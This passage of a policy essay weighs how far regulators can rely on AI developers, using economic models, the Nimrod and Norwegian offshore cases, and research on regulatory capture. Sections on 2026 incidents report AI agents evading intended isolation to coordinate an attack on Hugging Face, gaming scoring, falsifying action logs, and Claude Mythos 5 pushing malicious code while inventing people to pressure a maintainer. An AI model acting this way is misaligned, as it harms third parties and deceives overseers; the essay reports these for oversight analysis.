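A fixed rule written by a regulator with no knowledge of θ still has a loss of 1/12, so delegation is better only if b² + v is less than 1/12. When b is 0.2, b² is 0.04, so v must be below about 0.043, which is 52 per cent of the original variance. The firm should therefore make the decision only if it can resolve at least 48 per cent of the uncertainty. In the fire refuge example, a fixed rule is typically wrong by about 17 minutes, and the firm's own estimate would have to be typically wrong by no more than 12.5 minutes. If b is only 0.1, the firm needs to resolve 12 per cent of the uncertainty.

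This changes the argument that novelty favours the developer. The case for delegation depends on how far the firm's knowledge exceeds the regulator's. Suppose that for a familiar technology the regulator's error variance is 0.05 and the firm's is 0.005. The firm's lead is 0.045, which is more than the 0.04 loss from its bias, so delegation is slightly better than a fixed rule. For a new technology the figures might be 0.083 and 0.06. The regulator is less certain, but the firm's lead has shrunk to 0.023, so the fixed rule is better.

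The numbers also support Sabel and colleagues' emphasis on learning. With b at 0.2 and v at 0.06, the loss from delegation is 0.10. Removing the conflict of interest completely would reduce the loss to 0.06, while removing the firm's ignorance would reduce it to 0.04. The firm's ignorance does more harm than its conflict of interest whenever v is larger than b².

The calculation still assumes that the firm's errors average zero, which is generous to the firm. Overconfident engineers will underestimate the precautions they need, as Leveson's argument about confirmation bias would suggest, and this has the same effect as a larger b even if they hide nothing. If b is 0.1 and overconfidence lowers the estimate by another 0.1, the firm behaves like one with a bias of 0.2.

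### What OpenAI did not know about its own agents

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how little a frontier AI developer may know about what its systems will do. The company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigate on its premises.

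METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers mainly the week of the attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and around 700 joined the attack. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many agents given them looked for ways to deceive the scoring system. OpenAI was still revising its understanding of what had happened weeks later, during METR's investigation.

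The agents also falsified parts of the record of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. Developers rely on such records to find out what their systems have done, so false entries can mislead them. A faulty pressure gauge can mislead an engineer too, but engineers know how gauges fail and can check one against another.

Outside specialists had not expected the attack either, and one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it had been a surprise. It may still have been foreseeable. METR's investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it cannot show how much warning OpenAI had.

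METR has since proposed questions that independent investigators should answer after incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, these include whether different copies of a model colluded, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. The developer has most of the evidence needed to answer these questions but does not necessarily know the answers.

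### Whether knowing the most is enough

Supporters of developer responsibility can reply that the developer still knows more than anyone else, and the July incident largely supports this. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and depended on it for more than a thousand transcripts and, after they pointed out gaps, for fuller data. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR said that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. A regulator without OpenAI's cooperation would have learned much less.

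But delegating to a firm may be worse than setting a fixed rule, even when the firm knows more than anyone else. In the model with b at 0.2, if the firm has resolved 30 per cent of the uncertainty and the regulator has resolved none, the expected loss is 0.098 under delegation and 0.083 under the fixed rule.

The comparison is less clear in practice because someone has to write the rule. OpenAI already intended to keep its agents apart, so a law requiring this might not have prevented the attack. A more detailed rule would have had to anticipate how the agents would get around the isolation, which OpenAI itself had failed to do. The developer's advantage is therefore a good reason to make it do most of the searching for hazards, but a weaker reason to let it decide, from what it has found so far, that a system is safe enough.

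The developer also has to pass on what it finds. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that an AI system used only inside a company has no customers to complain about it and no outside researchers to study it. Like SB 53, New York's law requires only summaries of the risks from such systems. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and register with the state, but they do not have to register individual systems. A proposed federal law would let officials demand a model's code and data, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

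The attack on Hugging Face affected another company, so it could leave evidence outside OpenAI. METR also mentions a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI described in a conference talk. Outsiders would be much less likely to discover a breach of that kind if the developer did not report it.

Bank supervisors can at least compare each year's predicted loan defaults with the actual defaults. Frontier AI has no comparable record of predictions and outcomes, so neither developers nor regulators can say precisely how much of the uncertainty developers have resolved.

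## Whether a less expert regulator can test a safety argument

A regulator can sometimes learn how safe a system is without understanding how it works, by considering what the firm would disclose if it had favorable safety evidence. Economists developed this idea in the 1980s, and it gives theoretical support to assumption F, that regulators are better placed to judge a safety practice than to write a detailed rule for one.

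### What a firm's silence reveals

If firms can withhold evidence but not fake it, as in Arve and Honryo's model, each firm that discloses puts pressure on the next to do the same. The economist Paul Milgrom worked this out in 1981 for sellers who can prove the quality of a product. Suppose the quality of a safety system lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If a regulator assumed that silent firms were average, at 0.5, every firm above 0.5 would show its evidence. The rest would then average 0.25, so once the regulator lowered its estimate to match, those above 0.25 would disclose too. The estimate halves at each step, and after five steps only the worst 3 per cent have reason to stay silent. A regulator who assumes the worst about anything missing therefore learns the quality of every system.

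Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that this regulator has to understand what the firm wants and which facts the firm must have, but doesn't have to be able to discover those facts. A less astute regulator may still do well if informed parties with opposed interests compete to persuade it, since one will reveal what the other leaves out. This is an argument for giving a union or a campaign group access to the firm's evidence, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed.

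The result fails if the firm might have no evidence. Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, showed this in 1985 for company managers. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager knows nothing or is hiding bad news. Similarly, the developer of a new technology can often say, truthfully or not, that nobody has yet found a way to measure the risk.

Suppose the firm has probability p of holding evidence that establishes its system's quality, and otherwise has none. The regulator can check any evidence it sees but cannot check whether the firm has any. Let t be the regulator's estimate of the system's quality when the firm shows no evidence. A firm with evidence will show it only if the system's quality is above t.

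Two kinds of firm are then silent. A share 1 − p of all firms have no evidence, and their average quality is ½. A further share pt are hiding results below t, and their average is t/2. The regulator's estimate must equal the average across both groups:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt].

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = √(1 − p) / [1 + √(1 − p)].

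When p is 1, the threshold t is 0 and no firm has a reason to hide its evidence, as in Milgrom's analysis. Firms with evidence stay silent if their quality is below about 0.24 when p is 0.9, and below about 0.41 when p is 0.5.

The regulator also has less reason to suspect silent firms when p is lower. At p = 0.9, about 68 per cent of silent firms are hiding a bad result, so an official who accuses one will usually be right. At p = 0.5, only 29 per cent are, so most of the firms an official accused would be innocent.

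Suppose the regulator approves any system whose estimated quality is at least 0.4. It refuses silent firms when p = 0.9 but approves them when p = 0.5, including every firm that knows its system falls short. Firms are equally honest and officials equally intelligent in both cases, but in the second case officials have less idea what evidence to expect.

A required list of tests can restore that expectation. If the law requires every firm to run a certain test and report the result, the regulator knows that the firm has a result, so p is 1 for that test and a missing report counts as a failure. An official can enforce this without being able to judge the design. In the earlier fire door example, a duty to report every test would have revealed the five tests that the firm left out. Drug regulation already works this way in part. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies must submit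 detailed trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins.

Prescribing some tests is therefore most useful where the regulator knows least, even under a law that otherwise sets goals. Someone still has to write the list of tests, and it covers only dangers that someone has thought of. A list written before July 2026 would probably not have included a test for whether 1,200 isolated AI agents could set up a message board. The theory also assumes that someone reads the evidence and that firms cannot get away with false statements. Both assumptions failed in two well-documented cases.

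### Who checked the Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006 belonged to a type of reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying for more than 30 years. Regulations introduced in 2002 had required a safety case for military aircraft, and the Nimrod already had one. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

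BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005, according to a summary reposted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

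The safety case missed a danger that had built up over decades. Ducts carrying very hot air ran close to parts of the aircraft that fuel could reach. The manufacturer had added a cooling system with more hot ducting in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct. As with New Zealand's rotting houses, several design decisions combined to create the danger. Here there was also a warning when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished.

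Finding that danger would have taken engineering skill, but someone who knew nothing about aircraft could have seen that the work was incomplete. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and about 30 per cent "unclassified". Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not tell its customer how many, but a reader could have counted them in its reports. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of those reports.

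In the disclosure model's terms, p was 1, because the method required an entry for every hazard on the list and anyone could recognise a blank as bad news. The checking failed because the people who were supposed to look did not, and because the ministry was customer, co-author and approver at once. The government later accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations, including a new independent authority for military airworthiness, which Haddon-Cave (2009) particularly welcomed in his *Nimrod Review* statement.

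### A regulator that found the faults and trusted the repairs

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority checked for problems and often found them. The Office of the Auditor General (2019), which reports to Norway's parliament, examined how the authority had supervised four offshore and onshore sites, mainly between 2013 and 2017.

One was Goliat, an oil platform operated by the Italian company Eni. Between 2012 and 2017 the authority repeatedly recorded breaches there, including poor control of ignition sources, meaning anything that could set fire to leaking gas. In January 2016 it still agreed to let Eni start using the platform if Eni and its partner Equinor could document that they had met certain requirements. It then held a meeting at which the companies described their progress, but did not ask for the documents. The authority knew at the time that Eni itself did not fully know what work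 remained.

It had brought in Equinor to check Eni's preparations. Equinor reported great uncertainty about how much work the ignition sources still needed. The report became available only after the authority had given its consent, and the authority never asked to see it. Eni claimed to have corrected the serious breaches when it had not. The authority stopped production in autumn 2017, after someone raised concerns about the platform's electrical system. By then, Goliat had been operating for about a year and a half.

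Officials had to check for themselves in this case because Eni's answer was wrong, so distrusting only companies that gave no answer would not have been enough. At Mongstad, an onshore plant run by Equinor, officials knew about repeated gas leaks and a large maintenance backlog. In 2016 they audited the management system there without checking the condition of the plant, and a serious gas leak followed later that year. Equinor's own investigation showed that the company had known more about the problems than it told the authority.

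The authority was also slow to use its powers. During the period the auditors studied, it halted operations once and never imposed a fine. After each of the serious incidents in 2010, 2012 and 2016, it ordered Equinor to work out why the company's earlier corrective measures had failed. The ministry had been judging the authority's effectiveness largely by what the companies said about it at annual meetings.

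The responsible minister, Anniken Hauglie, replied that the four cases were unusually demanding and did not represent the authority's overall work. The auditors answered that they had chosen sites that particularly needed supervision, and that the authority had watched these more closely than usual. The sample therefore cannot show how often Norwegian supervision fails, but it does show that supervision failed even under this closer attention. The auditors also found that the authority generally handled accidents and reports of concern well. In its *Annual Report 2019*, the authority described the criticisms as a yardstick for many of that year's initiatives.

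Neither case is good evidence that regulators cannot understand a safety argument. Norwegian officials understood the ignition problem well enough to record it year after year. They lacked proof that the company had fixed it, which an inspector with ordinary training could have obtained. But these cases may be unrepresentative, because investigators can easily spot an unread report or an unchecked repair in the files. If an official reads everything, visits the site and still misses a subtle flaw, the files will contain no sign of the mistake.

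### Staff and pay

Checking repairs in person takes staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked Congress to fund almost 2,900 full-time posts for the 2025 financial year, when the country had just over 90 operating power reactors. It stations inspectors permanently at the plants and buys further analysis from the government's national laboratories. Ordinary federal salaries were capped at about $195,000 that year, but a 2024 Act gave the commission more freedom to recruit specialists and pay some of them more.

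The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under EU law, had a little over 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and administrators. It hired technology specialists as contract staff, on basic salaries of roughly €4,000 to €5,000 a month before allowances. It also sought outside contractors, for about €9 million, to help test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

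The AI Office does not look hopelessly understaffed, since only a handful of companies build frontier models, but pay is a greater difficulty. In 2025, leading AI companies advertised salaries above $300,000 for research engineers, several times what the AI Office offered. Hopkins argued that a safety case regime needs inspectors who could work for the company, and by that standard the gap between regulator and industry was far wider in AI than in nuclear power. Britain narrowed the gap somewhat by offering up to about £145,000 for technical posts at its AI Security Institute.

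### A public body that runs its own tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation founded in 2023. It cannot approve or ban a model, but it can produce its own evidence instead of relying on what a developer chooses to show. In April 2026, for example, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described Anthropic's new model as a step up from earlier models at simulated multi-stage attacks.

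UK AISI has published some results that a developer might have preferred not to publicise. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 finding that models had cheated in every one of the institute's tests of hacking ability. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Other results were reassuring. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues examined whether four models, including a version that Anthropic had not yet released, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. They found no confirmed case.

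The institute's worst accident happened during one of these tests. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, leaving the internet connected and the developers' misuse filters switched off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project, then invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

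AISI's security team noticed the activity only because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the test. It had also set up some tasks wrongly, so that they appeared to the agent to have no legitimate solution, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as the models improved. AISI said it had not anticipated behaviour this severe. Public testers can evidently overlook the same risks as developers, and they can create hazards when they test dangerous systems.

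### Two accounts of one incident

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved this way, and the two agreed on the basic facts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counted nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the limits of the test, which fits AISI's figures.

The institute's researchers recreated the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Some models from other companies behaved similarly. Anthropic had reached a compatible view in August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security, a tendency toward motivated reasoning, and a willingness to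 do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. A regulator deciding whether to approve a newer model would need to know which explanation is right. Better training should also improve a model's behaviour in ordinary use, but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may be as dangerous as earlier ones.

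Both organisations had an interest in the answer. Anthropic sells the newer models, and AISI had designed the test that went wrong. An explanation based on the model's character would reflect less badly on AISI, although it published its own mistakes in detail. If officials had seen only the developer's account, they might not have known that the question was unresolved.

### Who decides what the tester may see

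AISI could turn off the developers' filters for the July test because they allowed it to, as what it calls a "trusted testing partner". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for overseeing AI and gives the institute the lowest of four ratings for its ability to correct or stop a system. No Act of Parliament established the institute, and developers can withdraw their cooperation whenever they like. If one refuses to share a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public.

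Events in September 2026 showed that a foreign government could also interrupt that cooperation. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two GPT-6 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a new model to the institute. The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, summarises a Telegraph report that the White House had reversed the request by 11 October.

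The interruption lasted weeks, at a time when new models were appearing within weeks of each other. AISI can use a released model as any customer can, with the filters on. That is a poor substitute for testing it without them, and it comes too late to inform the decision to release.

In offshore oil, the HSE's specialists had much less information than the operator, but the operator could not lawfully produce oil until the specialists were satisfied. AISI has rare technical skill but no power to block a developer in this way. If a developer stays silent, the institute can draw Milgrom's sceptical conclusion but cannot act on it.

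### Models that never reach the market

AISI can at least ask for a model that a company has announced. But a company may also use a powerful model internally for months, often removing safeguards and letting the model change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper argue that regulators cannot reliably find out which such models exist, let alone what they can do.

Part of the difficulty is when the duties begin. The laws in California and New York require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A model may gradually go from experiment to everyday tool without anyone clearly deciding to deploy it. Under the EU's code of practice, developers write a detailed report on a model's abilities and risks when they put it on the market. When a developer only uses a model internally, officials mainly receive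 a high-level description of the company's procedures.

Internal models also change faster than the documents that describe them. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily throughout February while connecting it to new tools. Each change may be too small to require a new disclosure under the company's own criteria. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessment describes.

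In the disclosure model, the regulator knows there is a system to ask about. A regulator that does not know a system exists won't notice that the developer has said nothing about it.

A duty to register each large internal model would help in the same way as a required test, because officials would know what evidence to request without having to understand the model. Kwon and Casper's comparison of the laws dates from January 2026, and some voluntary access has developed since. In July AISI described early lessons from attacking the monitoring systems that frontier companies use internally. That work gives a public body some knowledge of conditions inside these companies, but again only where the companies agree to it.

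### Knowing enough to ask good questions

Even with full access, officials would have to discuss the evidence with people who know more. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call the skill this takes "interactional expertise", the ability to talk about a field as a specialist would. They distinguish it from "contributory expertise", the ability to do the field's work. People acquire interactional expertise by spending years in conversation with specialists.

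Collins tested himself in 2006, after decades of studying physicists who look for gravitational waves. He and a physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins. If an official can learn to question engineers that fluently without being able to design a platform, assumption F looks reasonable for a mature industry.

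Officials can learn from conversation only what the specialists know, though, and with new technology that may not be enough. An official who had talked to OpenAI's engineers every day before July 2026 would have come to believe, mistakenly, that the agents were working in isolation, because that is what the company intended. Specialists in a new field may also disagree about what counts as a good test, leaving an outsider with no settled standard to learn.

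Rost argues that an inspector has to be as capable as an AI system to check what it can do. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium without being as capable as the people who built the plant. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and Rost cites research in which models recognised tests with up to 80 per cent accuracy. Rost acknowledges that the six cases cannot show whether oversight is failing because the systems are so capable or because the institutions are weak.

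AISI's July incident counts against the strongest version of this claim. Mythos 5 may have been better at hacking than most of the people supervising it, but the security team caught it by noticing unusual network traffic, and a volunteer's refusal stopped the malicious code. Watching what a system does can take much less skill than working out everything it might do. But watching works only after the system has started to act, and AISI admitted that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

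Questioning the system itself is less reliable. When the institute's researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about some of the simulated situations, it said that attacking would harm real people, but it frequently attacked in those same situations.

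## Whether reliance on industry experts biases regulators

Regulators that want officials who can question engineers knowledgeably often hire people who have worked with them in industry, and some of those people later return to it. Critics of goal-setting expect this exchange of staff to bias regulation in the industry's favour. Researchers have measured some of its effects, but mostly in fields very different from safety engineering.

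### What would count as proof of capture

People often allege capture on thin evidence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, propose a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should first state what the public interest requires, clearly enough that a critic could disprove it. They must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's. They also need evidence that the industry intended this shift and that its actions plausibly account for an appreciable part of it.

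Regulatory capture is hard to prove. In 2005, for example, Britain stopped requiring operators to resubmit their safety cases every three years. To call this change capture, Steinzor would have had to show that it left platforms less safe than the law intended and that the operators had brought it about. The HSE's practical reasons for the change would be evidence against capture unless she could show that they were a pretext.

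Agreement between a regulator and a firm meets none of these conditions, because the firm may be right or both sides may have made the same honest mistake. An industry's gain from a decision is also not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to take the railways' view as it grew older. Scholars have often cited the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it records only what Olney expected to happen.

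Stanley and Wdowin (2018), in *Getting Regulation Right*, use a looser standard. They count frequent exchange of staff and routine advance notice of safety inspections as evidence of capture. Either practice may have an innocent explanation. For example, Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, found that the American regulator announced 99.9 per cent of its inspections of oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. The inspectors came by helicopter and needed to know that the landing pad would be free.

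Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that the stricter test will miss some real cases because it requires intent. An official who has absorbed the industry's assumptions over years of friendly meetings counts as captured only if companies deliberately cultivated those assumptions for their own benefit, even though the official may overlook a hazard either way.

Goal-setting also makes the test harder to apply. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that researchers could take the public interest from the statutes a legislature has passed. Anyone can see when an official has accepted fewer lifeboat places than a statute requires, but if the statute requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, a lenient decision may look like a reasonable one. Most researchers have therefore studied the narrower question of whether officials with ties to an industry decide differently from their colleagues.

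### Officials who came from the industry

*In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) examines the attitudes of Australian nursing home inspectors. It finds that identifying with the industry, sympathising with the problems homes had in meeting the standards, and not being tough were distinct attitudes, though people tend to lump them together as capture.

One study found that inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to hold less tough attitudes. Identifying and sympathizing with the industry was linked to hoping for a job there, not to having been a senior manager. But the inspectors' attitudes and careers explained little of how toughly they enforced the standards. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite the same study as showing that inspectors who identified with the industry were more likely to give homes good ratings. Both accounts can be true if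 the effect exists but is small.

Makkai and Braithwaite conclude that capture depends on an inspector's situation and is not a fixed trait acquired from a former job. They call limits on moving between the industry and the agency a flawed policy. They also found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so an inspectorate could become more lenient over time even if no individual inspector's views changed.

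Evidence from finance points the same way. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) who had worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, lawyers hired from private law firms got neither tougher nor softer results than their colleagues.

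### Officials who hope to join it

The clearest evidence of bias concerns regulators' future jobs. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examines about a million decisions by the US Patent and Trademark Office between 2001 and 2015. Many of the examiners who decide whether to grant patents leave after a few years for law firms that file applications. The office assigns applications more or less at random within narrow technical groups, so examiners cannot favour a firm by picking its easy cases.

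Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. The lower figures allow for the possibility that some examiners are generous to everyone and some firms file better applications. Patents granted to an examiner's future employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker inventions.

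Tabakovic and Wollmann found evidence that admiration for a firm's work does not easily explain why examiners both granted its applications and wanted to join it. Examiners were more generous not only to their eventual employer but also to other firms in its postal district, which might have hired them but had not. They also favoured firms near the universities where they had studied, an area where they often went on to work. The bias was stronger in years when firms were hiring.

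Even so, the study does not fully meet Carpenter and Moss's test, because it shows that decisions moved in the firms' favour but not that the firms intended this. Tabakovic and Wollmann say that a tacit understanding, or just a social norm, would produce the same evidence as an explicit deal. The overall benefit to a firm may also have been modest. The law firm that hired the most examiners (48) had only 54 per cent of its applications granted, against 63 per cent for all applications.

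SEC lawyers who hoped for better jobs seem to have been tougher enforcers. About 31 per cent of the lawyers whom deHaan and colleagues traced left for private law firms. The more often the new firm defended clients against the SEC, the harsher the lawyer's record had been. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm in the top quarter for such work had 28 per cent higher damages and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the company's chief executive. Firms that defend such cases presumably want lawyers who know how to win them. Some results were weaker, however, for lawyers who worked in Washington or who joined firms with many former SEC staff.

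The study covers only cases the SEC chose to bring, which could hide leniency. Suppose ten companies deserve penalties of $1 million, $2 million and so on up to $10 million. A lawyer who pursues all ten wins an average of $5.5 million, while one who drops the five smallest wins an average of $8 million and looks tougher, despite letting five companies escape. To check for this, deHaan and colleagues compared cases that had attracted much press attention, where the SEC had less freedom to do nothing, with other cases and found no difference. Hayes (2015), in *Discussion of "The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes"*, still thought the study's limitations were too great for meaningful conclusions.

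For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi collected the online CVs of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. More regulators left for banks when enforcement was heavy than when it was light, the opposite of what we would expect if officials earned jobs through leniency. The economists suggest that strict and complicated rules make people who understand them more valuable to banks, which could tempt officials to write needlessly complex rules. In *Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2015), they warn that the evidence is not conclusive. It compares states and years, so it cannot show whether an individual examiner went easy on a future employer.

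*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* studied financial firms that hired former regulators. It also found little evidence that these firms received lower fines or faced less enforcement in the two years before and after the hire. The study used only public enforcement records, and concluded that any exchange of favours was at least not flagrant.

### Officials who give up pay to keep the option open

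These studies identify officials who were tempted by an industry job only after they have taken one. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) observes the temptation while officials are still in government. Senior American officials whose basic salary reaches a certain threshold may not contact their old agency on official business for a year after leaving. Officials who want to stay attractive to industry therefore have a reason to keep their salary just below the threshold.

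In payroll records covering 22 million federal employees, salaries at 35 agencies cluster unusually just below the threshold. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 31 per cent of the regulators in those agencies gave up pay, about $11,000 on average, to stay under it. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its cluster appeared only after that.

The agencies with clusters also issued fewer rules, and their rules cost companies less to follow. Kalmenovitz and colleagues think this fits theories of capture better than the idea that officials become stricter to show off their skill. But these agencies differ from others in many ways that might affect how many rules they write, such as how closely elected politicians supervise them. Fewer rules may also be better for the public, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues take no position on this. Their study provides strong evidence that many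 officials value a future industry job, but much weaker evidence that this changes what they do.

### How far the results apply to safety

The patent and SEC results conflict less than they seem to, because the two jobs reward different behaviour. An SEC lawyer who wins a large award against a company shows skill in public, whereas a patent examiner who rejects an application annoys the firm that filed it and impresses few people. An official who finds a subtle flaw in a safety case is somewhere in between. The operator will see the official's ability but may not welcome the finding, and other employers won't learn of it if the safety case is confidential.

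Supervision matters as well. A supervisor must sign off a junior patent examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp". Cox and Thomas (2019) write in *Revolving Elites* that SEC staff work together and several levels of management review their work, which leaves one person little room to do favours. They worry more about the leaders who decide what the agency will pursue. Teams of specialists at the HSE review offshore safety cases, which is closer to the SEC's way of working. But if only one official understands some part of a new technology, that official may have as much freedom as a patent examiner.

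The most direct evidence on safety comes from offshore platforms in the Gulf of Mexico. Closing a large platform could cost its operator over $900,000 a day, so inspectors could face personal pressure from workers, who reportedly told them things like "there goes my bonus". The commission that investigated the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster described one inspector who negotiated for a job with a company while inspecting its platforms.

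Muehlenbachs and colleagues could not trace inspectors' careers, but they measured the effect of sending more inspectors to a platform. When bad weather closed part of a district, the regulator sent extra inspectors to the platforms that helicopters could still reach. Weather, rather than suspicion about a platform, therefore determined where the extra inspectors went. An additional inspector led to more penalties and more severe ones. This may be because companies find it harder to talk an inspector out of a penalty when a colleague is present, or because more inspectors notice more faults, and the study could not separate the two effects. Accidents fell afterwards, but they were too rare for the researchers to rule out chance.

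Nobody has done a study like the patent one for safety cases, and it would be difficult. If the HSE refused safety cases as often as the patent office refuses applications, detecting a bias of 8.5 percentage points with the usual statistical confidence would take about 265 decisions that concerned an assessor's future employer. If a tenth of decisions did, 100 cases a year would provide only ten, and the study would take more than 25 years. A similar study of frontier AI would take far longer because there are only a handful of developers. The lack of measured bias in safety regulation is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

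### Influence over AI policy

Researchers studying the industry's influence on AI policy have so far mostly asked experts what they have seen. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (shaping which questions officials consider), thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine mentioned its control of information. Seven mentioned officials' deference to high-status people, and seven mentioned the industry's influence on the media.

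The specialists worried mainly that this influence would leave AI with no rules, weak rules, or rules that served some aims at the expense of others. Carpenter and Moss call the weakening of rules "corrosive capture", to distinguish it from companies' use of regulation to keep out competitors, which is an older worry. The interviews show which channels informed people consider important, but cannot show how much any channel changed a law.

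The philosopher Thomas Metcalf draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025). He argues that AI regulation is especially prone to capture and that the resulting harm may outweigh the benefits, so even people who favour such regulation in theory should oppose it in practice. Dickinson, who prefers general law, takes a similar position.

Carpenter and Moss distinguish between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. Only under strong capture would it be better to abolish the rules or replace them completely. Metcalf's conclusion therefore requires strong capture, but the case studies in Carpenter and Moss's book mostly found limited influence. Those studies concerned older American agencies, and AI regulation may turn out differently,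 but a risk of some capture is not enough to establish his conclusion.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. European standards bodies set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to write these standards, which mainly concern high-risk uses of AI such as screening job applicants. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies.

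A majority of seats gives companies an opportunity to weaken the standards but does not show that they used it. Company engineers may also be the only people who know whether a proposed test would work. A better study would compare successive drafts, record who proposed each change and assess whether the changes made the requirements easier to meet. Unlike a count of seats, that would provide evidence on the last two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

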